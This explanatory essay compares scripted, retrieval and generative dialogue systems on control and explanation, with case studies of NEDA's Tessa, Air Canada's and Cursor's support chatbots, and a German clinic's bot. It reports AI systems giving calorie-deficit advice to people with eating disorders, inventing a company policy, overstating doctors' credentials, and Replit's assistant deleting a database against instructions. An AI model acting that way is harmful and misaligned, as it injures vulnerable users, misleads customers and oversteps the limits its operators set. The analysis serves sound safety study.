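# Control and explanation in high-stakes dialogue systems: learned models, scripts and hybrid designs

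## How conversational systems choose what to say next

A conversational system, or chatbot, is a computer program that exchanges messages with a person in ordinary language. The survey *Deep Learning for Dialogue Systems* (Yan, Li and Yu, 2022) divides these programs into task-oriented systems, which complete a predefined job such as booking a table, and chit-chat systems, which keep up an open conversation on any topic. Counselling and customer service fall between the two, because the client may talk about anything while the organisation running the program still has a job to finish. A component called the dialogue manager decides the next step using the dialogue state, a stored record of the facts collected, the steps done and the requests still open.

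In some of these conversations, a wrong sentence can injure the person who reads it, cost them money or bind the company that runs the program. Human professionals work under fixed obligations in such cases. A nurse on a telephone line must ask certain questions, often in a set order, because the answer to one decides whether the next makes sense. She must not make certain statements, such as a diagnosis. In an emergency, she must set everything else aside and send the caller to someone who can act. Her employer also needs a record that it can use months later to defend what she told the caller. A high-stakes conversation is one with requirements like these, whether a nurse or a program conducts it.

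Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot for its outpatients, and a patient types "I stopped taking my tablets". The right advice depends on facts that the message does not contain, so the clinic wants the chatbot to find out which medicine the patient stopped taking and when, and then to ask about symptoms. The chatbot must never advise the patient to restart a medicine or change a dose, and it must call the duty nurse if the patient mentions a seizure or thoughts of suicide.

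### Rules written in advance

In a rule-based system, people write every possible reply and the conditions for giving it. They usually arrange these as a tree, in which each node holds a message and each branch has a condition on the client's answer. For example, if a client's message contains a word for stopping and a word for medicine, a clinic's system might display "Which medicine did you stop taking, and when?" and record "stopped" in the dialogue state. The client's answer then determines the next node.

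With this design, the clinic's pharmacist can read every sentence the program can display, and a programmer can trace the tree to prove that no path reaches the closing message without passing the question about symptoms. Explaining a reply takes almost no extra work, because the log lists the rule that caused it. *Dialogue Management for Conversational AI*, a doctoral thesis by Marek (2023), names predictability and controllability as the main advantages of rules.

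However, the guarantee only covers what happens after the program has assigned the message to a branch. Many chatbots with written rules leave that assignment to an intent classifier, a learned model that sorts messages into categories. *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World*, a 2022 paper by Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues on chatbots for health counselling, describes a smoking-cessation program of this type. If a classifier puts "I stopped taking my tablets" under "treatment completed", the program will follow the wrong branch exactly as the experts wrote it, though the log will show where the mistake happened.

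### Stored replies, ranked by a score

A retrieval-based model also draws on replies that people wrote, but no written rule decides which of them comes next. With c for the conversation so far and R for the set of stored replies, the model calculates a score s(c, r) for every r in R and returns the reply with the highest score:

reply = argmax s(c, r), over all r in R

The score usually comes from a neural network that has learned which replies tend to follow which messages in example conversations. Simpler systems score a stored reply by the words it shares with the conversation. For example, BM25, a standard search-engine formula, raises the score for each shared word, and raises it more for rare words.

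The clinic can be certain that whatever the client reads is a member of R. It cannot be certain that the reply fits. Say the clinic also offers help with giving up cigarettes, and R therefore holds the sentence "Well done, stopping is a big step". A message that begins "I stopped" may well pull that sentence to the top of the ranking. The pharmacist approved it for smokers. For a client who has just dropped an epilepsy drug it is dangerous, and no amount of proofreading of R would have caught the problem. Başar and colleagues write that retrieval and rules carry no risk of harmful content because humans craft the responses. That is true of the sentences one at a time, and it overlooks harm that comes from the place where a sentence turns up. (A set of replies that the program may use only at one point in the conversation reduces the problem, at the price of bringing written rules back in.)

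The choice of reply also becomes harder to explain. An investigator can print the scores and see that one reply got 0.81 and the runner-up 0.78. With BM25, she can see which words made the difference, but a neural scorer's calculations contain nothing a person could read as a reason. Some designers also make the reply depend less on the score. Başar and colleagues mention an HIV counselling chatbot whose developers made it randomly skip the top-ranked reply to reduce repetition.

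### Replies composed token by token

A generative model has no stored replies. It builds a new one out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole reply y₁ … yₙ is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(reply | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, go through a single step of this calculation. The network converts the whole conversation so far into a list of numbers, h. It compares h with a learned vector wᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary and obtains a raw score, zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a learned constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

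pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Their worked example is a customer-support system that has received a refund request and has four possible next tokens, each of which starts a different action. The tokens' raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Action that the token starts | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
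|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A procedure called the decoder then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, which here is always the order lookup. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the system sometimes denies the request even though denial has by far the lowest score. This happens in about one in fifty runs at temperature 1 and one in thirteen at temperature 2. Operators can remove the least probable tokens before the draw, either by keeping only the k most probable (top-k) or by keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (top-p). Both methods filter tokens by probability and not by meaning, so a harmful continuation with a high probability stays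 in.

The model adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the calculation for the next one, so early choices strongly influence the rest of the reply. If the reply to "I stopped taking my tablets" happens to open with "That's great", the most probable continuations are congratulations.

The clinic can guarantee very little about the content of such a reply. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens, too many for the pharmacist to read in advance. The clinic can estimate how often bad replies occur, or it can put a separate program between the model and the client to check each reply. The log could hold a complete record of how the sentence was produced, with every probability at every step, but the duty nurse would learn next to nothing from it.

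Clinics still have a good reason to want generative models. A client may write that she stopped taking her tablets because her sister's funeral was on Tuesday and she could not face the pharmacy. A generative model can produce a reply that addresses both the funeral and the tablets, while a dialogue tree can do so only if someone thought to write a branch for that situation.

### Control and explanation

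Control is the power of the people responsible for a system to decide which outputs can occur and when. They exercise it through hard and soft constraints. Program code enforces a hard constraint, so an output that violates it cannot reach the client. A soft constraint is a rule that the model receives through its instructions or training, which makes violations rarer but still possible. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. A hard constraint would have been a database account without permission to delete.

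Hard constraints are limited because code can only test for what a programmer can specify. A clinic can instruct a model to "never give advice on doses", which covers everything the clinic means. A filter that blocks every reply containing a number followed by "mg" always enforces its rule, but the rule is much narrower and would allow "Take two tomorrow to catch up."

The word "explanation" can refer to a readable trace, a rationalisation or a faithful explanation. A readable trace is a log of the steps that led to a reply, such as the rule that fired, the record that the program looked up and the score of each candidate. A rationalisation is a plausible story that a person or a model supplies afterwards. When a user asks a large language model (a generative model trained on very large amounts of text and steered by instructions) why it gave a certain reply, the model generates the answer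 token by token, just as it generated the reply. Nothing in that procedure forces the answer to match the causes, though experimenters have tried to measure how often it does. A faithful explanation identifies what actually caused the reply. An investigator can test it by changing only the supposed cause and checking whether the reply changes. The log of a rule-based system normally passes this test, because the program uses the rule to pick the reply.

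A system can be easy to control and explain without being accurate or safe. A chatbot that answers every message with "Please telephone the clinic" is fully controlled, and anyone can explain its replies, but it doesn't help people who have already tried phoning. Rabanser and colleagues, who borrow their concepts from aviation and nuclear engineering, give separate measures for these properties. To measure consistency, they run the same task several times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. A system that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score doesn't show whether a system is right.

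They use "predictability" to mean that a system's stated confidence matches its record, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. When Marek or Başar and colleagues call generative models unpredictable, they mean that nobody can foresee the output. A model's confidence could match its record even if nobody could foresee its output.

To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtract the product from one. Severity runs from 0.25 for a low-level violation to 1 for a grave one. A chatbot with minor violations in 4% of its tasks gets 0.99, and so does a chatbot with grave violations in 1% of them, though few clinics would regard the two as equally good. The group leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average hides rare catastrophes. *Reliability Engineering for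 AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in systems that act on a user's behalf, where most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. These distinctions may still matter as models improve. In tests on two benchmarks of 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The benchmarks did not include counselling, so the result applies to a clinic by analogy at best.

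### Why a learned model is hard to hold to a rule

An engineer can change a rule-based system by editing the relevant rule, but a trained network has no single place where such a rule is stored. In the formula for the raw score, each token has one vector wᵢ, which the model uses in every conversation. If an engineer lowered the score of the token "stop" until it never appeared, the model could no longer ask "When did you stop?". The rule against dose advice concerns what a sentence means to a client in a certain situation. That meaning depends on h, which the network recalculates at each step from all its parameters. Further training on good examples shifts many parameters at once and may well make dose advice rarer, but nobody can identify a single parameter that now holds the rule.

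This also applies to written instructions, because they enter the model as more text. The network combines the parts of its context through an operation called attention, which gives each earlier position a weight. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case of a three-word context, the last position puts 30.9% of its weight on "refund", 44.0% on "order" and 25.1% on "please". The weights always sum to one. In a long counselling session, the clinic's rule is a couple of dozen tokens among the thousands that the client and the model have produced since, and no mechanism reserves a share of the weight for it. This reasoning from the mechanism does not show how often a model will fail to follow the rule. A real model stacks many attention operations in many layers, and developers train it to give instructions priority, but because that priority is learned, it is not guaranteed.

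Small changes in the wording of a request also matter. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of two requests that should have the same result, and they measure how far a system's success rate falls when testers rephrase the task. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured how much the text of the answers varies. She sent everyday requests to two small models 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0, the figure was 0.24 when she repeated the request exactly and 0.57 when she swapped in synonyms or rephrased it slightly. For a small Llama model run on her own hardware, it rose from 0.09 to 0.27. This evidence is thin, because Nicholson is the only author and works for a company in the field, both models are now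 old, and her measure counts any difference in wording, including harmless paraphrase. A changed question may also deserve a changed answer. Still, her results suggest that a tester who has approved one reply to "I stopped taking my tablets" can't assume the system will reply the same way to "I've come off my tablets".

The figure for exact repeats is more surprising. At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the top token, so the same message should produce the same reply every time. Replies can still differ because computers round, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. To save time, a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. The company Thinking Machines Lab argued in a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that this is the main reason almost all commercial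 services give varying results, since the batch size changes with the load on the server. Willison (2025), a programmer, found the argument convincing, though he had believed the popular account that results vary because parallel processors finish in random order. The clinic's client may therefore get a different reply because more people were using the service at that moment.

A difference in the last digit can change the choice only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared requests run alone with the same requests run in a batch of 32. In one test with a very small open model, 62 of 32,640 token choices changed, all where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. But a long answer contains many choices, and one change can alter everything after it. In a separate experiment on school mathematics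 problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions. Extra training that widened the gap between the top two tokens reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Engineers can also remove the variation at the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Across 50 trials with an eight-billion-parameter model, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode gave only one output in every test. The deterministic mode slowed the program by about 34% on average, and the developers recommend it mainly for debugging.

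A clinic can therefore get repeatable replies if it runs its own model and accepts slower responses. Repeatability helps somewhat with explanation, since an investigator can replay a conversation and vary one thing at a time. It adds no control over content, because a deterministic model that gives dangerous advice in response to a certain message will give it to everyone who sends that message. A clinic that rents a model over the internet may not be able to replay conversations at all. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, a provider may put a new version behind an unchanged model name, and then nobody outside the company can regenerate last year's reply. Hydari and Iqbal advise operators to log the exact context that the model received, its raw output, every action and lookup that followed, and the decisions of any filter. For a rented model, this log may be the only record that the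 clinic can produce in its defence.

### How small risks add up

Suppose testing puts the chance of a rule violation at 1% per reply. A counselling session may well have 30 replies. If the replies are independent, the chance that none contains a violation is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 26%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate of about one violation in 3,000 replies. The benchmark measure pass^k, the share of tasks that a system completes in all of k attempts, shows the same compounding across repeated attempts.

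Independence is a strong assumption here, because it means that a violation in the third reply makes one in the fourth neither more nor less likely, whereas in a real conversation the third reply is part of the context for the fourth. If violations cluster, fewer sessions contain one. In the extreme case, one session in a hundred goes wrong at every turn and the other 99 are clean, so the chance that a session contains a violation is 1%. If no session contains two violations, that chance is 30%. The expected number of bad replies is 300 per thousand sessions in all these cases, but the clinic's lawyers may care more about how those replies are distributed across sessions than about the average.

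The 1% figure may itself be inaccurate, because testers often try single messages or short exchanges. If the clinic's instructions lose influence as a session grows longer, later replies will have a higher rate than the tests showed, and 26% will be too low even if the independence assumption introduces no error.

### What rules cost

Written rules are probably the better choice for some conversations, but they can miss what clients say in their own words. "Binned my pills", "not bothering with the citalopram any more" and "I've come off them" all mean what the rule for stopped tablets was meant to catch, but a keyword rule of the kind above catches none of them. The client then usually gets some version of "Sorry, I did not understand that". When a message reports suicidal thoughts in words that the rule writers did not foresee, this fallback is itself a failure to escalate.

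Trees also impose a rigid order. A client may answer two questions in one message or return to something from ten minutes earlier, and the program still asks its next scripted question unless its authors planned for the case. Planning for every case takes a lot of work, since a script of ten questions with three possible answers each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. Authors limit the work by letting branches merge again, but after a merge the program treats clients from different branches the same way unless someone adds rules to carry their earlier answers forward. Marek considers the dependence on experts and the poor handling of unexpected situations the limiting factors of the whole approach.

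Finally, scripted chatbots become boring because their finite stock of sentences runs out. Başar and colleagues report that users tend to stop after one session in programs designed for several. They treat this as a problem of engagement, but in a high-stakes conversation it is also a problem of compliance, because a client who has left doesn't answer the question about symptoms, even if the script requires it.

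## Tessa: a scripted eating-disorder program that began to generate replies

Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a nonprofit, offered on its website from February 2022 to May 2023. Psychologists had designed it as a rule-based system and tested it in a randomised trial. Later in 2022 the company that ran the software added a generative model, and in May 2023 users reported that Tessa was giving weight-loss advice to people with eating disorders.

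### The scripted program and its trial

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built Tessa. The team started from Student Bodies, an online eating-disorder prevention course based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues explain in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022) that the course had worked better with human moderators, but that moderators cost too much for a program meant to reach large numbers of people. The team therefore rewrote the course as eight scripted conversations, called Body Positive, for a chatbot from the company X2AI, which later changed its name to Cass.

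People wrote every message in the course. The company's platform supplied a crisis module triggered by keywords. It also supplied a learned classifier that sorted users' answers into positive, negative and unsure so that the script could respond in a suitable tone. Chan and colleagues call the system a hybrid for this reason, though none of its learned parts could generate text.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months, a small effect. At six months, the chatbot group's odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times those of the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The trial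 found no difference between the groups in depression, anxiety or acceptance of the thin ideal. A waiting list is a weak comparison because it can't separate the benefit of this script from the benefit of having any program to follow.

### Failures of the scripted version

Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments, and seven team members divided up the transcripts to look for bad replies. Many of the bad replies were fixed praise, because the script was meant to be encouraging and often followed an open-ended question with the same cheerful message whatever the user had typed. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and the next message called it awesome that she could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user answered a question about healthy eating goals with "Don't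 eat", and Tessa replied, "Take a moment to pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work".

The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used the classifier to choose between messages. Tessa then answered "Don't eat" by thanking the user for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this reply no longer praises the user's plan not to eat but doesn't address the plan either.

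Sorting the answers also caused errors. The classifier once classified "No, sorry" as a yes. A user who wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting myself" set off the crisis module, which asked whether she had thought of taking her life and then kept her in a loop until she left. Repairs could cause errors too. After the team added a reminder for people who had not entered a user ID, some who typed "STOP" kept receiving messages.

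From March 10, 2020, after many such corrections, the reviewers found only a few minor errors in another 26,305 comments. They had no shared criteria and did not measure how often they agreed, so this result depends on their judgement. Still, they could usually correct a fault by editing a sentence or a rule, and they could read the new version before any user did.

The most common problem was harder to fix by editing the script, because users kept asking about things it did not cover. One user asked what "no fat talk" meant just after Tessa had prompted her to commit to it, and the script had no answer. The team wrote standard messages that stated the chatbot's limits and directed the user back to the script. These messages probably annoyed users, but they kept unreviewed advice out of the conversation.

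### The question-and-answer feature

Cass later added a component that could answer such questions. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described it as an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used a generative model and was part of a 2022 systems upgrade. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) places the upgrade after Tessa's launch on NEDA's website. Rauws said that Cass had restricted the data to authoritative sources and that generated answers came with disclaimers.

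NEDA received a complaint in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who directs an eating-disorders association in Massachusetts, had screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. Rauws says this text was scripted and did not involve generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. If both are right, Tessa's stored messages already included some that the clinical team had not reviewed. Rauws also says that NEDA reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines in early 2023. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

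In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline staff, who had just voted to unionize, that it would wind down the helpline and use more automated technology, namely Tessa. Thompson later denied that Tessa was a replacement, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had never designed it as one. But news of the closure drew many people to the chatbot, including some with a history of eating disorders, although the team had built it as a prevention program for other users.

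Sharon Maxwell, a consultant whose eating disorder had begun in childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also mentioned skinfold calipers, which measure body fat. Maxwell replied that she had used them during her eating disorder, and Tessa suggested where to buy some, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023). Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and it still recommended a calorie deficit.

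Maxwell published her account on May 29. A NEDA vice-president, who had earlier told reporters that Tessa "can't go off script", at first called the account a lie, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30.

### Who authorised the change

Thompson says that Cass never told NEDA about the generative feature and that NEDA would not have approved it. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she describes an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming". Rauws says that the change was part of NEDA's contract and that Cass kept to the contract's terms. Neither of them quotes a clause, and their accounts could be compatible if the contract let Cass upgrade its platform without announcing each upgrade. NEDA did not pay for the service, which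 may have given it less say over changes.

At first, the people responsible for Tessa could not explain its replies. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who no longer took part in its development, told WIRED in *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) that she did not know how the advice had got into the program. Thompson quoted Rauws as still trying to find out how a closed system had delivered it. With the original design, an investigator could have searched the script for the sentence and, if it was missing, concluded that another component had produced it. Accounts still conflict. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) calls Tessa a scripted flow and not a generative chatbot, which contradicts what Rauws told reporters.

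### What the 0.1% figure leaves out

Thompson told VentureBeat that "off messaging" had occurred in only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). That is about 25 messages, which matches Cass's count for the holiday weekend as reported in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), so the figure came from the company whose product was in question. Cass's count included instructions to reduce calories, but it is unclear whether Cass would have counted something like the advice about snacks.

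The share of messages that were bad is also lower than the share of users who received one. In Chan and colleagues' study, users sent about 22 comments each, and Tessa sent about 44 messages to each user. If conversations that weekend were equally long and the 25,000 messages include only those sent by users, about 1,155 people used Tessa, and 25 bad replies could have reached 2% of them. If the total also includes Tessa's messages, there were about 380 users, and the share could be as high as 6.5%. Both percentages are upper limits because they assume that no one received more than one bad reply, and Maxwell alone received several.

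Most messages to a chatbot could never lead to a diet tip. Suppose that 500 of the 25,000 asked about food or weight and that all 25 bad replies were answers to those. The rate for people who asked such questions would then be 5%. People with eating disorders are especially likely to ask them, and the answers can do them the most damage. The expected harm is a sum over groups of users:

expected harm = Σ n × p × h

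Here n is the number of replies a group receives, p is the chance that a reply is bad, and h is the damage a bad reply does to someone in that group. NEDA's 0.1% is the average of p over all replies. It leaves out h, so it would be the same whether the 25 replies went to journalists or to people in relapse.

Two points count in NEDA's favor. According to Cass, many visitors that weekend were testing Tessa with questions about weight loss, so the usual rate may have been lower. Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaining to NEDA, though this is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots. A lack of complaints is weak evidence in any case, because some users might be grateful for a diet tip. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safer for Whom?* that people with eating disorders may see weight loss as a personal goal and not as a symptom.

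The same researchers tested whether newer models protect all users equally. They gave three open-weight models 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum, with and without short user biographies, and had another language model grade the answers by clinically informed criteria. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a biography. An explicit sign of an eating disorder raised the safety scores by 10 to 14 points. Scores also varied with the user's race, gender and, most of all, body size, differences that an overall average would hide. A disclaimer did not make harmful advice safe under their criteria, so the disclaimers Rauws mentioned would not have improved Tessa's score. The study covers only single exchanges, and its grades depend on the judge model.

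Thompson also blamed "bad actors trying to trick Tessa" and cited a 600% rise in traffic. Some people may well have tried to trick it, but Maxwell and Conason asked plain questions, and both mentioned an eating disorder. If an attacker could obtain diet advice, either the stored messages already contained it or the program could do more than select from them. Junk traffic would also make the 0.1% figure less reassuring, because it adds harmless messages to the total. If genuine users received the bad replies, the rate among those users was higher than 0.1%.

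### When a tested component is replaced

Once Cass added the generative model, the program could send messages that nobody had written in advance, even if the script was unchanged. The commentary *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* cites the case as evidence that flaws can occur even after validation in randomised trials, but the trial had not validated the version that failed, because the women in it had talked to a program without the generative model.

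Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, warn that results for a rule-based chatbot may not apply to one that uses AI, and that results for an AI chatbot may no longer apply after an upgrade. They also take Tessa's misplaced praise as a sign that it was never truly rule-based, but the transcripts suggest otherwise. The praise came from fixed messages that ignored the user's answer, and the team relied partly on the learned classifier to correct it.

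Change control is the practice of recording every change to a system, assessing its effects and repeating the relevant tests before release. Reddy and Reddy match Tessa's failures to security controls from the US standards agency NIST, and they include weak change control among those failures. How much testing a change needs depends largely on how it affects the possible replies. A new scripted sentence gives a clinician one more item to read. A new classifier adds no replies but may send users to different messages, so testers should rerun old transcripts through it. A generative model can produce too many replies to read, so the team needs new evidence about them, possibly from a new trial. The makers of Woebot, another mental-health chatbot, later ran such a trial before adding generated text to their scripted program more widely.

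Repeating the old tests might not have revealed that Tessa could now generate replies. A tester who worked through the eight conversations and gave the expected answers could have seen the same messages as in 2020. To find the difference, she would have had to ask something outside the script, preferably about weight.

Reddy and Reddy propose a filter as a further safeguard. It blocks text that matches certain patterns, such as "deficit" or a number followed by "calories", and a language model judges each answer before the user sees it. They report that the design stopped every unsafe prompt in a test with synthetic examples. The patterns they list would have caught the calorie deficit that Tessa recommended to Maxwell, but not the advice to eat fruit instead of chips. Blocking that advice would have depended on the language model's judgement.

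Other developers have kept to scripts. Sharp (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, reports high satisfaction among 230 users of JEM, a rule-based chatbot she helped design. The respondents chose to take part, so people who disliked JEM may be missing from the sample, and the survey can't show whether JEM prevents illness.

A scripted program still needs someone to read its transcripts. In January 2022, a month before Tessa appeared on NEDA's website, Chan and colleagues recommended regular review even for a "finalized" program, because any later change might introduce new faults. Their reviewers took up to two hours to read 4,000 to 5,000 lines. At that pace, one person could have read all 25,000 messages from Tessa's last weekend in 10 to 13 hours.

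## Air Canada and Cursor: support chatbots that misstated company policy

NEDA and Cass never agreed in public on who had authorised Tessa's new component. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal decided the narrower question of whether Air Canada owed a passenger money because its website chatbot had misdescribed a refund. In April 2025, an AI support agent for the code editor Cursor told customers about a login policy that did not exist.

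### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page of the website with the airline's policy, under which it did not accept requests after travel was complete.

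Moffatt booked the outbound flight that day for $794.98 (all sums here are in Canadian dollars) and the return flight on November 16 for $845.38. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but no evidence showed whether they had discussed applying afterwards. Moffatt applied on November 17. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed out the link and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt filed a claim for $880.

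### Negligent misrepresentation

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that his reliance caused a loss. The duty arose from the relationship between a company and its customer. Air Canada mainly argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said.

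Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

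Air Canada also argued that the correct information was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of a website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not give the tribunal a copy. It lost this point for lack of evidence, so the decision leaves open whether a suitable contract term could have protected it.

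Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. He accepted $380 as the reduced fare because Air Canada, which was best placed to know the real figure, gave no evidence of a different one.

Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision mentions no evidence about how the airline wrote or tested the replies, so this finding seems to rest mostly on the contradiction between the reply and the page. Because he applied a negligence test, good records of testing would have given the airline more to argue. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards what is effectively strict liability, which means liability regardless of how careful the company was.

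The decision does not establish what technology the chatbot used, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT's public release, and the reply contained emphasised text and a link. Both details are consistent with a stored message written by an employee, but neither is conclusive. The case is good evidence about who is responsible for a chatbot's reply, but not about how language models fail.

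### Cursor's login policy

In April 2025, users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI program. According to Fortune, the email described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new policy, but Cursor had no such policy. eWeek quotes the email's claim that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

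Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, wrote on Reddit that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines, and he apologised for the incorrect reply. NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* reports that the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and, according to Truell, was investigating whether this had caused the problem. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he later wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that AI handled support emails first, that the company now labelled AI replies, and that it had refunded the customer who raised the issue. The logouts apparently came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections it created unwanted sessions.

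The false policy may have done more damage than an ordinary wrong answer, because the reply told customers who had reported a fault that there was none. If they had believed it and stopped reporting the problem, the company would have lost information it needed to find the bug. Fortune mentions reports of cancelled subscriptions, while eWeek mentions threats to cancel.

### What the companies could explain

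An adequate explanation of either reply would have identified where the text came from, which policy applied and who had approved the wording. Both companies could state the correct policy once a customer complained, but their public accounts of the errors contain little else.

| | Air Canada | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reply | Not disclosed | An AI program, with no known document behind the rule |
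| Policy that applied | No requests after travel is complete | No limit of one device |
| Who approved the wording | Not disclosed | Apparently nobody |

The page linked in the Air Canada chatbot's reply contradicted the reply, though the link might look like a source. An investigator could have checked whether the reply depended on the page by editing the page and asking the question again. The airline could presumably have found the real source by searching its stored messages or asking its supplier.

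The policy Cursor's chatbot described did not exist, so nobody could have approved it. But someone had decided to let a model email customers under the name Sam without an employee reading its answers first. A full explanation would have included that decision and the checks made before it. The new labels tell customers that a machine wrote the email, but they don't make the email more accurate.

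### Rulings and guidance since 2025

A German clinic later tried to use the lack of an explanation as a defence. In April 2025, the chatbot of Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments, was asked whether the company's managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. When asked two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", neither of which exists as a title in Germany. The two men are doctors but have no specialist training, and the clinic's website had never claimed that they did. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of May 12, 2026.

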